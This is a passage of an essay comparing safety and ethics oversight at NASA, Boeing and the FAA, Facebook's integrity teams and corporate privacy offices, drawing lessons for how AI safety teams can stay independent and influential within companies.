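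Rakova, Yang, Cramer and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners at 19 organisations. They found that companies often dealt with ethical problems only after outside pressure, such as press coverage. Much of the work depended on individuals who cared about it, and it often counted for little when companies measured their staff's performance.

Ali, Christin, Smart and colleagues (2023) interviewed technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into product development for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The paper calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because the workers had to win support for new practices that few colleagues were obliged to adopt. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and found it hard to quantify ethical concerns for colleagues who set goals in numbers. Frequent reorganisations also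 broke up the relationships they had built.

Suppose one of these workers suspects that a hiring tool marks down older applicants. The product manager's bonus depends on launching this quarter, so the worker offers to write the test herself. If he agrees, she gets access to the data and perhaps a fix. If he refuses, she can only try to persuade someone else. Three months later, a reorganisation gives the tool to a new manager who has never met her and owes her no favours. The health physicists could spend decades getting to know the same departments, and even they had to start again with each new group of students.

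Ali and colleagues also found that workers, especially those from marginalised backgrounds, took a personal risk when they raised ethical problems. A formal review would give them some protection, because finding a reason to delay a launch is part of the job when the rules require someone to look for one. Without such a rule, an objection looks like a personal decision to make trouble, and colleagues may hold it against the person who raised it.

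Both studies rely on the workers' own accounts, and product managers might have described some of the disputes differently. The studies also predate the release procedures that OpenAI now describes, which give some safety staff a defined role before the company can release a model.

### Privacy law as paperwork

A legal mandate doesn't guarantee influence either. Ari Waldman, a law professor, studied corporate privacy staff for *Industry Unbound* (2021), using interviews with scores of technology workers and internal company documents. These staff had a clear mandate. The European Union's data protection law, for example, requires companies to assess risky uses of personal data and build privacy into the design of their products.

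Many of the people Waldman met sincerely believed in privacy, but he found that their work mostly turned privacy duties into forms, training sessions and records. These helped companies show that they were complying while product teams went on collecting data much as before. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he had called such measures symbolic, drawing on the sociologist Lauren Edelman. She argued that companies respond to vague laws by creating policies and offices that look like compliance, and that courts come to accept these as compliance.

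This could happen without anyone acting in bad faith. For example, a product team might have to explain on an assessment form why its app needs users' location, and write "to improve the service". A privacy specialist who works with the team every day knows the answer is weak, but the launch is on Thursday and these are her friends, so she helps them word it better. The form is then complete, but the app still collects the same data.

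Waldman notes that companies buy software to automate their privacy assessments, and the software's designers decide in effect what the law requires. Their software can reduce a broad duty to the 12 questions that fit on the screen. Saxon's risk managers used the same power over design to bring their expertise into decisions.

Other researchers have been more hopeful. Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed leading privacy officers for *Privacy on the Ground* (2015) and reported that placing specialists in business units helped make privacy part of everyday decisions. Waldman doubted how far this went, and for *Designing Without Privacy* (2018) he also interviewed engineers, who had seen little of it in their own work. Some of the disagreement probably comes from whom the researchers interviewed. A chief privacy officer knows what the programme is supposed to do, but may not know as well as the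 engineers whether it has changed their work.

### What separated influence from capture

The privacy staff and the health physicists both worked closely with the people they oversaw, so the way each group got its facts better explains why their results were so different. A health physicist with a Geiger counter could find contamination whether or not the scientists mentioned it. A privacy specialist reading a form usually knew only what the product team had written. Wells Fargo's central risk staff were similarly limited when they relied on the division's own figures.

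The consequences of ignoring the specialist also mattered. The health physicists came back within two weeks and could see whether anything had changed. At Electroworks, an engineer who refused to estimate a project's risk would have had trouble getting it funded. A product team that gave a poor answer on a privacy form could often launch anyway, so it did not need good relations with the privacy staff.

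This explanation fits the cases, but I would not put too much weight on a pattern drawn after the fact from a handful of organisations. Field studies show how something can happen but not how often it does, and researchers tend to write about groups that did unusually well or badly. Huising's comparison is the strongest because the same laboratories dealt with both groups, but it is based on two groups at one university and 20 complaints, several of them about waste.

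Several of these specialists also dealt with hazards that other people already understood. Scientists have known how to detect and contain the radiation used in research since the 1940s, so the health physicists needed cooperation more than discoveries. An AI safety team often needs both. If it did unglamorous work for product teams, such as repairing broken tests or reading through failed training runs, it would probably earn some goodwill and find problems that nobody had thought to report. To check whether working so closely with product teams was leading to capture, the safety team could record what each of its reviews changed in the product. If a year of reviews had changed almost nothing, the team would need to find out whether the products had been safe or whether it had stopped asking for changes.

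## NASA and Boeing: safety engineers who depended on the programme they checked

On 16 January 2003, about 80 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke away from its fuel tank and hit the left wing. NASA engineers saw the strike on film the next day. Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam strike did. Safety staff attended the meetings about the strike but were largely silent. The investigators had expected a vigorous safety organisation, because NASA had told them that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem.

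### Safety staff on the programme's budget

NASA's centres, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston, employed safety specialists whose services each programme "bought". The shuttle programme decided how much safety work it needed, so the specialists who checked the shuttle depended on the programme for much of their livelihood.

A safety engineer who wanted to test whether foam could break the panels on the front edge of the wing would have needed money from a programme that also had to control costs and keep to a launch schedule. The results might have grounded the shuttle. The Board ran such tests itself after the accident, and argued that safety experts in a healthier organisation would have had the authority to run them beforehand.

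The reporting lines also overlapped. The head of the shuttle safety division at Johnson was also the shuttle programme's safety manager, and he represented NASA headquarters at important points in the process. Before each launch he ran a safety review for headquarters, in which he was supposed to assess his own activities independently.

The headquarters safety office signed a certificate of readiness for every flight. But a task force reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function with the authority to halt a critical part of a mission. The safety staff had some formal authority but very little real authority. They lacked the means to do their own detailed analysis, so in a dispute they could either approve the programme's work without checking it or argue against people who almost always knew more.

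NASA had been warned about these problems before. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but did not give its head that authority, and most safety staff still depended on the activities they oversaw for funding. Congress's auditors criticised the funding arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it. During the 1990s the agency gave a single contractor much of the shuttle's operation and cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. Safety careers lost prestige, which gave good engineers a reason to work on something else.

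### Three requests for photographs

The film did not show how badly the foam had damaged the wing, so the engineers who studied it wanted pictures of Columbia in orbit. On 17 January their chair, Bob Page, asked shuttle manager Wayne Hale about getting the pictures from the military, according to the Board's account reprinted in Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*.

Another group, the Debris Assessment Team, meanwhile estimated the damage with a program called Crater. Boeing had calibrated it on debris of about three cubic inches, and the foam was roughly 400 times larger. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the wing's heat-resistant tiles. The engineers discounted the result because Crater usually overestimated damage, but they also wanted pictures. On 21 January the team made two more requests, one by telephone through a contractor's manager and one by email from its co-chair,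 Rodney Rocha, to his own engineering department.

Hale asked a military representative the next morning to start planning. Linda Ham, who chaired the group managing the mission, then asked several managers, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anybody had a "requirement" for the pictures. None of the managers did, and NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

The team then learned that it would have to show a "mandatory need" for the pictures. It could do that only by showing that the damage was serious, but it had asked for the pictures to find out whether the damage was serious. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that this reversed the usual rule, under which engineers must show that a flight is safe. Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads.

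One member of the headquarters safety office, Mike Card, did try to help. On 22 January he raised the pictures with a safety manager at Johnson, who had heard that the strike was within past experience. He also raised them with Bryan O'Connor, NASA's highest-ranking safety official, who said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. A week later Card spoke to the head of space flight, who agreed to pictures only if they did not interfere with the mission, and NASA never obtained any. In Houston, a safety contractor asked whether safety staff had been involved in deciding that the strike was harmless, and was told that one of them had worked on the analysis and agreed with it.

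Budgets don't fully explain this. O'Connor worked at headquarters, outside the shuttle programme, but he still deferred to the managers, probably because he had no analysis of his own to set against their opinion. Ham had a reason to hope the foam was harmless, since she was due to help manage the next launch, which NASA might have had to delay if the foam was dangerous. She also believed that nobody could repair the damage in orbit, which would have made the pictures pointless, but no one had studied whether a repair was possible.

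### What the Board recommended and what NASA did

The investigators compared NASA with organisations that had better safety records. One was Naval Reactors, which runs the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had gone more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The people there who set technical requirements were not responsible for cost or schedule. They also took responsibility for safety as part of the engineering, instead of leaving it to a separate office that only inspected the work.

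Another comparison is the Aerospace Corporation, which uses its own laboratories to check US Air Force launches from the first design requirements until after the flight. The Board gave a failure rate of 2.9% for those launches and 14.6% for commercial ones. These figures came from a briefing at an Aerospace Corporation forum, and the Air Force may also have bought more reliable rockets, so independent checking probably explains only part of the gap.

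The main recommendation was an independent technical authority. Warwick quoted a Board member, Stephen Turcotte, as saying that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins". Headquarters would fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would write the shuttle's technical standards, decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse hazards and verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. It alone could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a standard. Waivers had become routine. 3,233 of them covered parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill the crew, and NASA had left more than a third of these unreviewed for ten years.

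This was gatekeeping, but the gatekeepers would also do the analysis, so they would not have to wait for the programme to tell them what damage the foam had done.

NASA (2004) accepted the findings in its return-to-flight plan and promised to comply with the recommendations. BTW Media reports that the agency created independent engineering capacity and flew again in July 2005, after an outside group judged that it had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before launch. The shuttle shed a large piece of foam on that flight too, and NASA paused flights again. By 2018, technical authorities in engineering, safety and health were part of the agency's checks on all its programmes (NASA, 2018). In February 2017, a team had begun reviewing whether these authorities still met the Board's intent.

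The shuttle made 22 more flights before it retired in 2011, and NASA lost no more crews. That record is only weak evidence that the reform worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 more safely without any reform.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

Aircraft makers have a more formal version of the same arrangement. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it, and the law lets the agency delegate much of that work to the manufacturer.

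The FAA and the company agree which rules apply and how the company will show that the design meets them. The FAA then chooses which items to check itself and which to leave to authorised company employees. If it delegates the approval of a new valve, for instance, one Boeing engineer tests the valve and another, acting for the FAA, reviews the test and decides whether the valve complies. The FAA issues the final certificate. It used to appoint and supervise these employees individually, but since 2009 Boeing has selected and managed its own.

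Boeing's 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's staff report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* lists the conflicted position of the employees who did certification work among the problems.

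Boeing had evidence of that conflict in 2016, when it surveyed its authorised representatives during the MAX's certification. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% were concerned about what might happen if they reported it. The survey was not limited to the MAX, and "potential" pressure could range from repeated questions about a deadline to a threat. People with a complaint may also have been more likely to reply, though fear of reporting pressure would have discouraged some of them. Even a much lower figure would be worrying among people who approved designs on the government's behalf. In 2021 the US Transportation Department's Inspector General found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough.

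It is harder to say how much delegation contributed to the crashes. Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* quotes the committee's finding that Boeing withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots "in several critical instances". Even if FAA engineers had checked every item themselves, they might have approved the same design if they had relied on the same incomplete facts. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan.

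The FAA could not easily do without delegation. Daniel Elwell, then the agency's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that taking back all the delegated work would require about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. He was defending his agency's practice, and the FAA could have taken back only some of the work. But money would not solve the whole problem, because an engineer who has spent ten years on Boeing's flight controls knows things about them that a government inspector would take years to learn. If the FAA hired that engineer, the knowledge would gradually go out of date.

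Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the representatives who do the delegated work. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each representative a manufacturer selects, gives representatives FAA advisers to consult, and prohibits managers from interfering with the representatives' work. The FAA must also review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before delegating approval of a critical design feature.

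An expert panel set up under the law found in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its representatives in a way that reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation. It also found that managers could still retaliate, particularly through salaries and the ranking of staff for furlough. The FAA renewed Boeing's authority in 2025 for three years. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume issuing some of the certificates that individual 737 MAX and 787 aircraft need before delivery, a task the FAA had taken back because of safety and quality problems. The FAA and Boeing were to issue these certificates in alternate weeks so that the FAA could compare the results.

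### Independent, involved, informed and informative

David Woods, who studies how organisations manage risk, advised the Columbia investigators. Congressional staff later asked him how anyone would design a safety organisation that met his criteria. Woods (2012), in *How to design a safety organization*, describes the usual problem as "cold water and an empty gun". A safety team raises doubts that stop work but has little to offer when managers ask what they should do instead. Managers listen for a while after an accident, then begin to leave the team out.

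His answer was that a safety organisation must be independent, involved, informed and informative. The two cases failed in different ways:

| Requirement | NASA's shuttle safety staff | Boeing's authorised representatives | The FAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent: can challenge senior managers' assumptions | No, the programme funded most of their work | No, Boeing paid and managed them | Legally, yes |
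| Involved: takes part in everyday decisions | Attended meetings but asked few questions | Yes | Only in the work it kept |
| Informed: finds out how the work is really going | Relied on the programme's analysis | Largely | Not about important parts of MCAS |
| Informative: uses what it learns to change decisions | No | Not reliably, where the FAA was concerned | Could not act on what it did not know |

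Woods acknowledges that the four requirements conflict. If NASA had moved every shuttle safety engineer to Washington and paid them from headquarters, the programme could no longer have cut their budget after an unwelcome finding. But they would have been even further from the engineers in Houston who were worrying about the wing, and the shuttle's managers would have had little reason to include them. Woods warns that a voice in senior management can leave a safety team "quite disconnected from operations", counting things that don't matter.

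Woods would therefore give the team its own money and leaders who answer to someone outside the normal chain of command, along with work that brings it into daily contact with the programme. The team might own the technical standards, grant waivers, or pay for training and repairs when it finds a weakness. Waste collection similarly brought health physicists into laboratories every two weeks. Woods proposes this design without testing it, although Naval Reactors and the Aerospace Corporation come fairly close to it.

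### Four kinds of dependence

In these cases, the safety engineers' closeness to the programmes they checked did less damage alone than their dependence on them. A safety team can depend on the people it checks for its budget, its orders, its members' careers or its opinion of its own work, and an enabling strategy does not create all of these kinds of dependence.

A company can avoid the budget dependence seen at NASA by funding its safety team centrally, even if the team spends every day helping product groups. The company does lose some feedback this way, because a group that pays for help will complain when the help is poor.

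A safety engineer can also work in a product team but report to someone outside it. The risk officer in Wells Fargo's branch division instead reported within the division.

Career dependence is harder to remove. Boeing changed how it managed its representatives, and the panel still worried about their pay and job security. A company can stop product managers from deciding safety engineers' pay and job security, but an engineer may still hope to join a product team one day, and colleagues tend to speak well of people who help them. Enabling work probably increases this dependence, since its success depends partly on being well liked.

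AI safety teams that follow the enabling strategy end up reviewing their own work, for example when they test safeguards they built. Trying to be fair doesn't remove their stake in the result, but the company can ask someone else to make the final judgement. NASA could have given the pre-launch review to an official who had not supervised the preparations. That official would also have needed the time and equipment to check the work directly.

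## Facebook's integrity teams and the fate of their proposals

The safety staff at NASA and Boeing reviewed other people's work, but at Facebook, which became Meta in 2021, the safety staff's own proposals had to pass a review run by other departments.

From 2017 these staff worked in "integrity teams" across the company, where engineers and researchers tried to reduce false news, spam and fake accounts. A task force called Common Ground worked on political polarisation. Chris Cox, the chief product officer, championed the work, according to the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020).

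A 2016 internal presentation at Facebook found extremist content in more than a third of large German political groups on the site. It said 64% of all joins to extremist groups came from Facebook's own recommendations. The Common Ground team suggested recommending a wider range of groups, and moving a fight about vaccines out of a parenting group into a temporary subgroup. It ruled out trying to change anyone's beliefs. In mid-2018 the team warned that some of its ideas were "antigrowth", because people might use the site less.

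The integrity teams built classifiers to detect harmful posts and "demotions" to make those posts less prominent. They did not set the goals of the news feed, the ranked stream of posts each user sees. Horwitz and Seetharaman do not describe the integrity teams as having power to stop another team's launch.

### Working against the feed's own score

Facebook's software gave each post a score for each user and showed the highest-scoring posts first. From early 2018 the score gave more weight to "meaningful social interactions", such as comments, reactions and shares. According to an internal note reported by CNN, staff had put the first version together in just over a month. Facebook replied that significant research had led to the change and that it had tested several versions.

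A demotion reduced a post's score by a percentage, so a post with a very high score could still outrank most others. If a typical post scores 300 and one that has started a furious argument scores 30,000, a 90% demotion leaves the second post with 3,000, still ten times the typical score. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that the average post scored a few hundred, but a data scientist found in 2019 that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts could reach a billion. One employee wrote, "Scary thought: civic demotions not working." An internal report that October, described in Bloomberg's *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content*, expressed concern that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams.

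Colleagues could also undo a demotion without meaning to. Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, explained how in a December 2020 note collected in Facebook's *Political Influences on Content Policy*. He believed that Facebook still judged experiments by total engagement, so an engineer who found a new signal that happened to favour demoted clickbait would see engagement rise and have a good case for launching the signal.

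Meta (2023) told the US Senate that it also judged product teams on safety and the amount of objectionable content. It said it would not consider an organisation successful if its changes increased both engagement and problematic content. Meta did not say how much weight it gave each goal.

### The "Eat Your Veggies" review

Every significant integrity change to ranking needed approval from engineering managers and from the public policy, legal, marketing and public relations departments. Employees nicknamed this review "Eat Your Veggies". If the departments couldn't agree, staff set out the different views and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, decided.

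Lindsey Shepard, a former product-marketing director who helped set up the review process, said it arose from reasonable concerns that overzealous engineers might let their politics influence the site. She said engineers used to autonomy had "maybe over-rotated a bit" after the 2016 election. Joel Kaplan, the head of policy, said he had approved some changes and tried to bring "discipline, rigor and responsibility" to vetting others, including their unintended consequences. Guy Rosen, the vice-president for integrity, said the review answered valid criticism that technology companies did too little to anticipate unintended uses of their products. His *Investments to Fight Polarization* gave the company's official reply to the Journal.

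These are good arguments for some kind of review. A ranking change altered what more than two billion people saw, and a few engineers with a poor definition of "divisive" could have done a lot of damage. An AI safety team would give much the same reasons for wanting to review a product launch. But the power to block changes serves the interests of whoever holds it, and at Facebook that included people whose job was to keep politicians on good terms with the company.

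By 2020, according to Cunningham, all significant launches in the news feed and recommendations, not only safety work, went through a cross-department review that included public policy. He complained that these reviews often focused on how launches would affect politicians and major news sources. Integrity changes were especially vulnerable to objections on those grounds because they usually worked by reducing someone's reach.

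Facebook usually explained that its policy staff contributed translation, political context and knowledge of regulation. A spokesman told Bloomberg that the company also consulted its human rights, civil rights and safety staff on its content rules. Cunningham wanted a firewall like the one between a newspaper's editors and its business side. One colleague replied that he was probably right, but following his advice could "hasten our own demise".

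### Sparing Sharing

Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, became head of the news feed integrity team in January 2017 and soon began pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users. Someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 posts gave the ranking system 100 times as many signals as someone who interacted with 15. The most active accounts were also far more partisan than average. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts.

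His team's proposal, Sparing Sharing, would have reduced the spread of content that these users disproportionately favoured. It would have most affected material popular with the far left and far right. Facebook's data scientists thought it would also help against spam and against coordinated campaigns like Russia's in 2016.

Kaplan and other executives objected that the proposal would punish honest enthusiasm. People who heard him said he asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop that shared many posts to sell cookies. Kaplan did not remember the example but said he had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. The question was fair, and a trial could have shown how much reach such publishers would lose.

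Zuckerberg heard both sides in a short meeting and approved the proposal with its weighting cut by 80%. If the full version would have halved a post's reach, the approved one might have reduced it by about a tenth. People briefed on the meeting said he also asked the team not to bring him something like that again. Uribe left within the year, frustrated that executives focused so narrowly on the effects on American politics. He agreed that proposals like his affected conservatives more in the United States, but said the opposite was true in other countries.

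Horwitz and Seetharaman report no measured effect for either version. What later happened to the proposal is also unclear. *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), an unpublished draft by congressional staff, uses the name "Sparing Sharing" for a different rule, which demoted posts from people who often shared misinformation. It cites an employee who complained in 2020 that Facebook had rolled back this safeguard although it already worked. When a senator asked Meta about Sparing Sharing, its written answer did not mention the proposal. Elsewhere in the document, Meta said the feed should represent the whole community, "and not only individuals excessively sharing lots of content", which was roughly Uribe's argument.

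### Changes that affected one side more

Another team wanted to build a system for classifying hyperpolarised content, but negative reviews from the policy team ended the project before it had any effect to measure. The Eat Your Veggies process also stopped a plan to suppress political clickbait more than other clickbait.

Integrity staff had found a larger network of accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even a rule against clickbait headlines reduced the reach of conservative content more overall. Facebook was already sensitive about this because it had been accused in 2016 of suppressing conservative news, although an internal review did not substantiate the accusations.

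A rule can affect two groups unequally because it is biased or because the groups behave differently. Suppose a clickbait rule demotes 30 conservative pages and 10 liberal ones. If three times as many conservative pages as liberal ones post clickbait, the rule treats both sides alike, but if equal numbers do, it is biased. A reviewer with the rigour Kaplan described would try to find out which is true.

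The documents disclosed in 2021 suggest that reviewers sometimes objected to the unequal effect itself. Cunningham's note describes a July 2020 veto of changes to group recommendations. The stated reason was that the changes could lead to accusations of "shadow-banning", or secretly limiting someone's reach, during the election. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin's *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash* describes an August 2019 post about a change to favour "high quality" news. The change relied on polls asking users which sources they trusted, and Facebook dropped it to avoid charges of anti-conservative bias.

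Documents from 2019 and 2020 show that Facebook rejected feed changes after the 2016 election because of their effect on one party. The company had earlier denied withholding any change for this reason, but its denial concerned the 2016 election, so the documents don't disprove it.

Other cases are harder to judge. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, reported that policy executives vetoed "correct the record", which would have told users when they had interacted with false news. The policy team also limited a tool that demoted "hate bait", posts that attract hateful comments without breaking the rules. Sources said both would mainly have affected the political right. Rosen denied that politics was the reason. He said the first tool had worked less well than hoped, and that people could abuse the second by flooding an opponent's page with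 toxic comments. The risk of abuse is a real flaw, but it is unclear from the published accounts who was right.

Facebook did adopt some proposals. Rosen pointed to an independent fact-checking programme with more than 60 partners, limits on recommending groups that broke the rules, and reductions in clickbait, and said that some changes had cost the company revenue. Nick Clegg, then vice-president of global affairs, argued in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* in September 2021 that a company can take research seriously without acting on every idea, and that some fixes have tradeoffs that are worse than the problem. A list of rejected proposals can't show by itself that the company rejected too many.

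Some of Rosen's examples look weaker beside the internal documents. He wrote that, of the hate speech Facebook removed, its systems detected almost 90% before anyone reported it. But the August 2019 post estimated that the company acted on about 2% of the hate speech on the site. Both could be true if, out of 1,000 hateful posts, Facebook removed 20, found 18 of those by itself, and left 980 in place. Rosen's first example was the 2018 change to favour friends and family, part of the push for meaningful social interactions. Facebook's researchers came to see some of the weights in that system as a source of the problem.

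### What an angry reaction was worth

In 2017 Facebook's ranking software began counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as much as five likes. The company wanted people to interact more, and a reaction seemed to show stronger feeling than a like. A staff member soon warned that this might favour spam, abuse and clickbait. Merrill and Oremus traced how the weights changed:

| Date | "Angry" reaction, in likes | "Love" reaction, in likes |
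|---|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first change | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation and low-quality news. In April Facebook introduced a demotion for posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, and in July staff proposed cutting the value of several reaction types to that of a like, or to nothing. Somebody stopped a worldwide version of the July proposal at the last minute. A staff member later explained that "the voice of caution won out", and that Facebook would not distinguish between emotions. This reasoning had some merit, since people also get angry about corrupt governments, and protest movements depend on that anger.

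The proposal succeeded in 2020 after further research showed that users disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts. When Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, "disturbing" content and graphic violence. The results confirmed the integrity staff's concerns about harm, and activity on the site did not fall.

In 2020 a Facebook team asked users which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Demoting the posts that the model predicted users would call bad reduced objectionable material in the feed, but people opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly, which left more objectionable material in the feed but did not reduce visits. Facebook approved the second version.

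### The 2020 emergency measures

One integrity team, Civic Integrity, focused on elections and political content. Before the 2020 US election, it developed 63 "break glass" measures to slow the spread of harmful posts in a crisis.

One of the most effective measures demoted each post in proportion to the chance that it broke the rules, so a post with a 10% chance of being hate speech dropped by 10%. An employee explained why this was better than removal. Facebook removed posts automatically only at 95% precision, where 95 of every 100 flagged posts are real violations. At that level its software caught about 1% of hate speech. Catching 10% would have required accepting a precision below 25%. If the site had 1,000 hateful posts, catching 100 of them would mean acting on more than 400 posts, over 300 of them innocent. Deleting those 300 would be hard to defend, but showing them a little lower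 in the feed does much less harm.

Zuckerberg had limited the strength of this demotion in the spring because it reduced meaningful social interactions. He later allowed it at full strength, but only for emergencies. In October he also delayed a measure to favour higher-quality news publishers, because he was concerned about changing people's news sources days before the vote. He approved it after the election. CNN and NPR became more visible, while the right-wing Breitbart and the left-wing Occupy Democrats became less visible.

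For a few measures, the congressional draft gives figures:

| Measure | What Facebook's documents report | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Demote posts from people who repeatedly shared misinformation | Possibly 42% fewer views of misinformation | 3 December |
| Stop boosting posts from groups that Facebook would not recommend | 4.4% fewer views of misinformation and other violations | 7 December |
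| Limit each user to 100 group invitations a day | 16–29% fewer confirmed invitations | 16 December |
| Stop recommending political groups | Before the change, 14.6% of recommendation views were of groups that Facebook later took down, against 0.8% for other groups | Kept |

The draft links the 42% fall to a measure launched on 5 November, but the internal chart dates the fall to late September and refers mainly to political groups. Misinformation's share of group views stayed flat, so other views must have fallen too. Facebook found no statistically significant effect of the invitation limit on the harms it cared about most, although the limit had slowed about 400 people inviting others to the first "Stop the Steal" group on 4 November. Jackson (2024) points out in *We Know a Little About Meta’s “Break Glass” Measures* that the public has details of only 12 of the 63 measures. Jackson helped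 write the draft, which is sharply critical of Facebook.

Facebook planned to remove most of the measures around 8 December, once violent incitement had returned to its pre-election level. It eventually removed at least 34, according to the draft. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported a lower count, of up to 22, based on an internal spreadsheet. Rosen said there had "never been a plan to make these permanent", and Meta told the Senate that it had turned some of them off "responsibly and gradually". But staff switched off three of the measures early by mistake, then left them off because the change was "not likely to be obvious" and restoring them wasn't worth the risk.

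By the end of November, users had created 321 Stop the Steal groups to spread the false claim that the election had been stolen, and Facebook acted against 43 of them. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led Civic Integrity, wanted a working group to study such claims. By his account, Rosen refused because even a study would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

On 6 January 2021 a crowd that believed the claim broke into the US Capitol. Fortune (2021) reported that Facebook managers approved several emergency measures at meetings that day, after the violence had begun. Nobody can say whether keeping the measures in December would have made a difference, because the president and several broadcasters were also spreading the claim.

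### The teams break up

In September 2018, managers told the news feed staff that priorities were moving "away from societal good to individual value". Cox left several months later over Facebook's plans for encrypted messaging, and Common Ground disbanded.

On 2 December 2020, Rosen announced that Facebook would disband Civic Integrity and divide its work among other teams. The company said this would spread the team's lessons more widely, and it had been discussing the plan with Chakrabarti and others since the summer. Frances Haugen, a member of the team who later disclosed the internal documents, told Congress that it felt like a betrayal of people who had sacrificed a great deal to protect the election. The timing was bad because the same people were needed to monitor the removal of the emergency measures.

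The team also clashed with the policy team, which had final approval over its work, and with the staff who ran the feed. In a performance review, Rosen told Chakrabarti that to meet expectations he needed "zero drama" in his work with other teams. Chakrabarti took this as an attempt to stop him from disagreeing. A manager might reasonably say it to someone who is hard to work with, but such a warning can discourage dissent whatever the manager meant.

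### Why the proposals failed

Cox's departure explains fairly little. He had lost most of these arguments before he left, which made him a much less useful sponsor than Bill Gates was to Microsoft's security team. He was also back as chief product officer by November 2020, shortly before the company broke up Civic Integrity.

The loss of engagement explains more, including the weaker "bad for the world" model and Zuckerberg's limit on proportional demotion. Haugen gave the same reason for Facebook not adopting a proposal to demote "deep reshares", posts that reach people with no connection to the original author. The company said it did use this demotion, but sparingly, because it also affected harmless posts. Netflix's engineers adopted the security team's login because it saved them days of work, whereas Facebook's integrity teams often asked the feed's engineers to accept a worse result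 on their main metric.

Engagement doesn't explain the angry reaction, though, or the vetoes in 2019 and 2020 over accusations of bias. According to the congressional draft, fear of political reprisals mattered more than engagement, and that seems right for the proposals with a recorded reason. Facebook approved the emergency measures when it feared a repeat of the criticism that followed the 2016 election, which suggests that integrity work advanced most easily when it protected the company as well as its users.

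The integrity teams could not overcome either objection because someone else made the decision. A veto over launches would have helped only partly. In 2017 it might have let them hold back the fivefold weight on reactions until somebody had tested it, and by 2023 many changes at Meta did go through an "Integrity Review" before launch. But Sparing Sharing and the later proposals would have changed a feed that was already running. To get them adopted, the teams needed a say in what the feed's score rewarded, which a veto over other people's launches would not have given them.

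Facebook could also have put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to end an emergency measure. The measures were temporary, so anyone who wanted to keep one had to argue for an extension. Facebook completed its assessment of the invitation limit in February 2021, about two months after lifting it. If the company had required that assessment first, it might still have lifted the limit, but not three weeks before the attack on the Capitol.

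## Meta's automated risk reviews and the sorting of launches by risk

In 2025 Meta began handing most of its pre-launch reviews to software. Zuckerberg could settle an argument over a major proposal like Sparing Sharing himself, but most launches are much smaller. Meta's *Privacy Progress Update* reports that privacy review alone covers an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices a month. Without an enormous staff, a company can look briefly at all of them or closely at only a few.

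### Human approval under the FTC settlements

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has supervised Meta's handling of personal data since 2012. Meta agreed to a second settlement in 2019 and paid a record $5 billion. According to a letter to the FTC from the Center for Digital Democracy (2025), an advocacy group, the resulting 2020 order requires Meta to assess the privacy and security risks of each new or modified product that collects or uses consumer data, and to document and implement safeguards.

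According to Meta's update, privacy specialists from several departments examined each project and decided what had to change before launch. If they disagreed with the product team, the dispute went to product and policy leaders and finally to the chief executive. Meta later checked whether the team had made the agreed changes.

The reviewers therefore had a veto, though a product team could appeal. Allyn and Bond (2025) reported in an NPR investigation, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal risks*, that people had until recently carried out almost all of these reviews, as well as Meta's integrity reviews. The reviewers had to approve updates before they went out to billions of users.

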